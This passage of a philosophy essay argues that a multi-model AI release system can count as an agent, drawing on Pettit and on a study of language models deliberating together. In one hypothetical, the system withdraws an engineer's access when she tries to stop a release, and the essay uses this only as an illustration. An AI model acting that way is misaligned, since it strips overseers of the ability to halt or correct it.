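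Flint and colleagues' finding that groups can overturn individual preferences is compatible with the extended claim. A model that changes its answer after reading what the others wrote has responded to new information, as people often do. The claim would be in danger only if the collective made the models act against beliefs and desires they still held.

The system's effects on the people around it don't conflict with vertical individualism either. An engineer who tries to stop a release may find that the system has withdrawn her access. The system has thwarted her as a locked door would, and her beliefs and desires still explain why she tried. Vertical individualism is therefore compatible with the claim that the system is an agent, whether or not its members are agents.

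### Do models need one another to think?

Pettit defends social holism only for human beings, so his argument does not settle whether a language model could think alone. Models learn from text that people wrote, but this is a causal dependence, which an atomist can accept.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had language models from three families make judgments alone and then deliberate. The tasks included estimating quantities from images, reviewing research papers and detecting hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent. Deliberation reduced the groups' errors more than pooling independent answers did, and the models' individual judgments were also better afterwards.

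The improvement looks like a causal effect of conversation, which an atomist would expect. To support holism about models, an experiment would have to show that a model with no partners cannot even try to apply a word like "secure" correctly. But a model with no partners might write its own attack on the program, see that the attack works, and withdraw its earlier judgment. It would then be like Blackburn's girl, who moves the chipped shell to the other pile at noon. If we count this as following a rule, atomism could be true of language models even if social holism is true of us.

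The release system can believe that a program is secure, in the modest sense in which Pettit's pigeon has beliefs, and can hold the program back when it stops believing this. It can do so even if neither it nor any of its members can wonder what security is.
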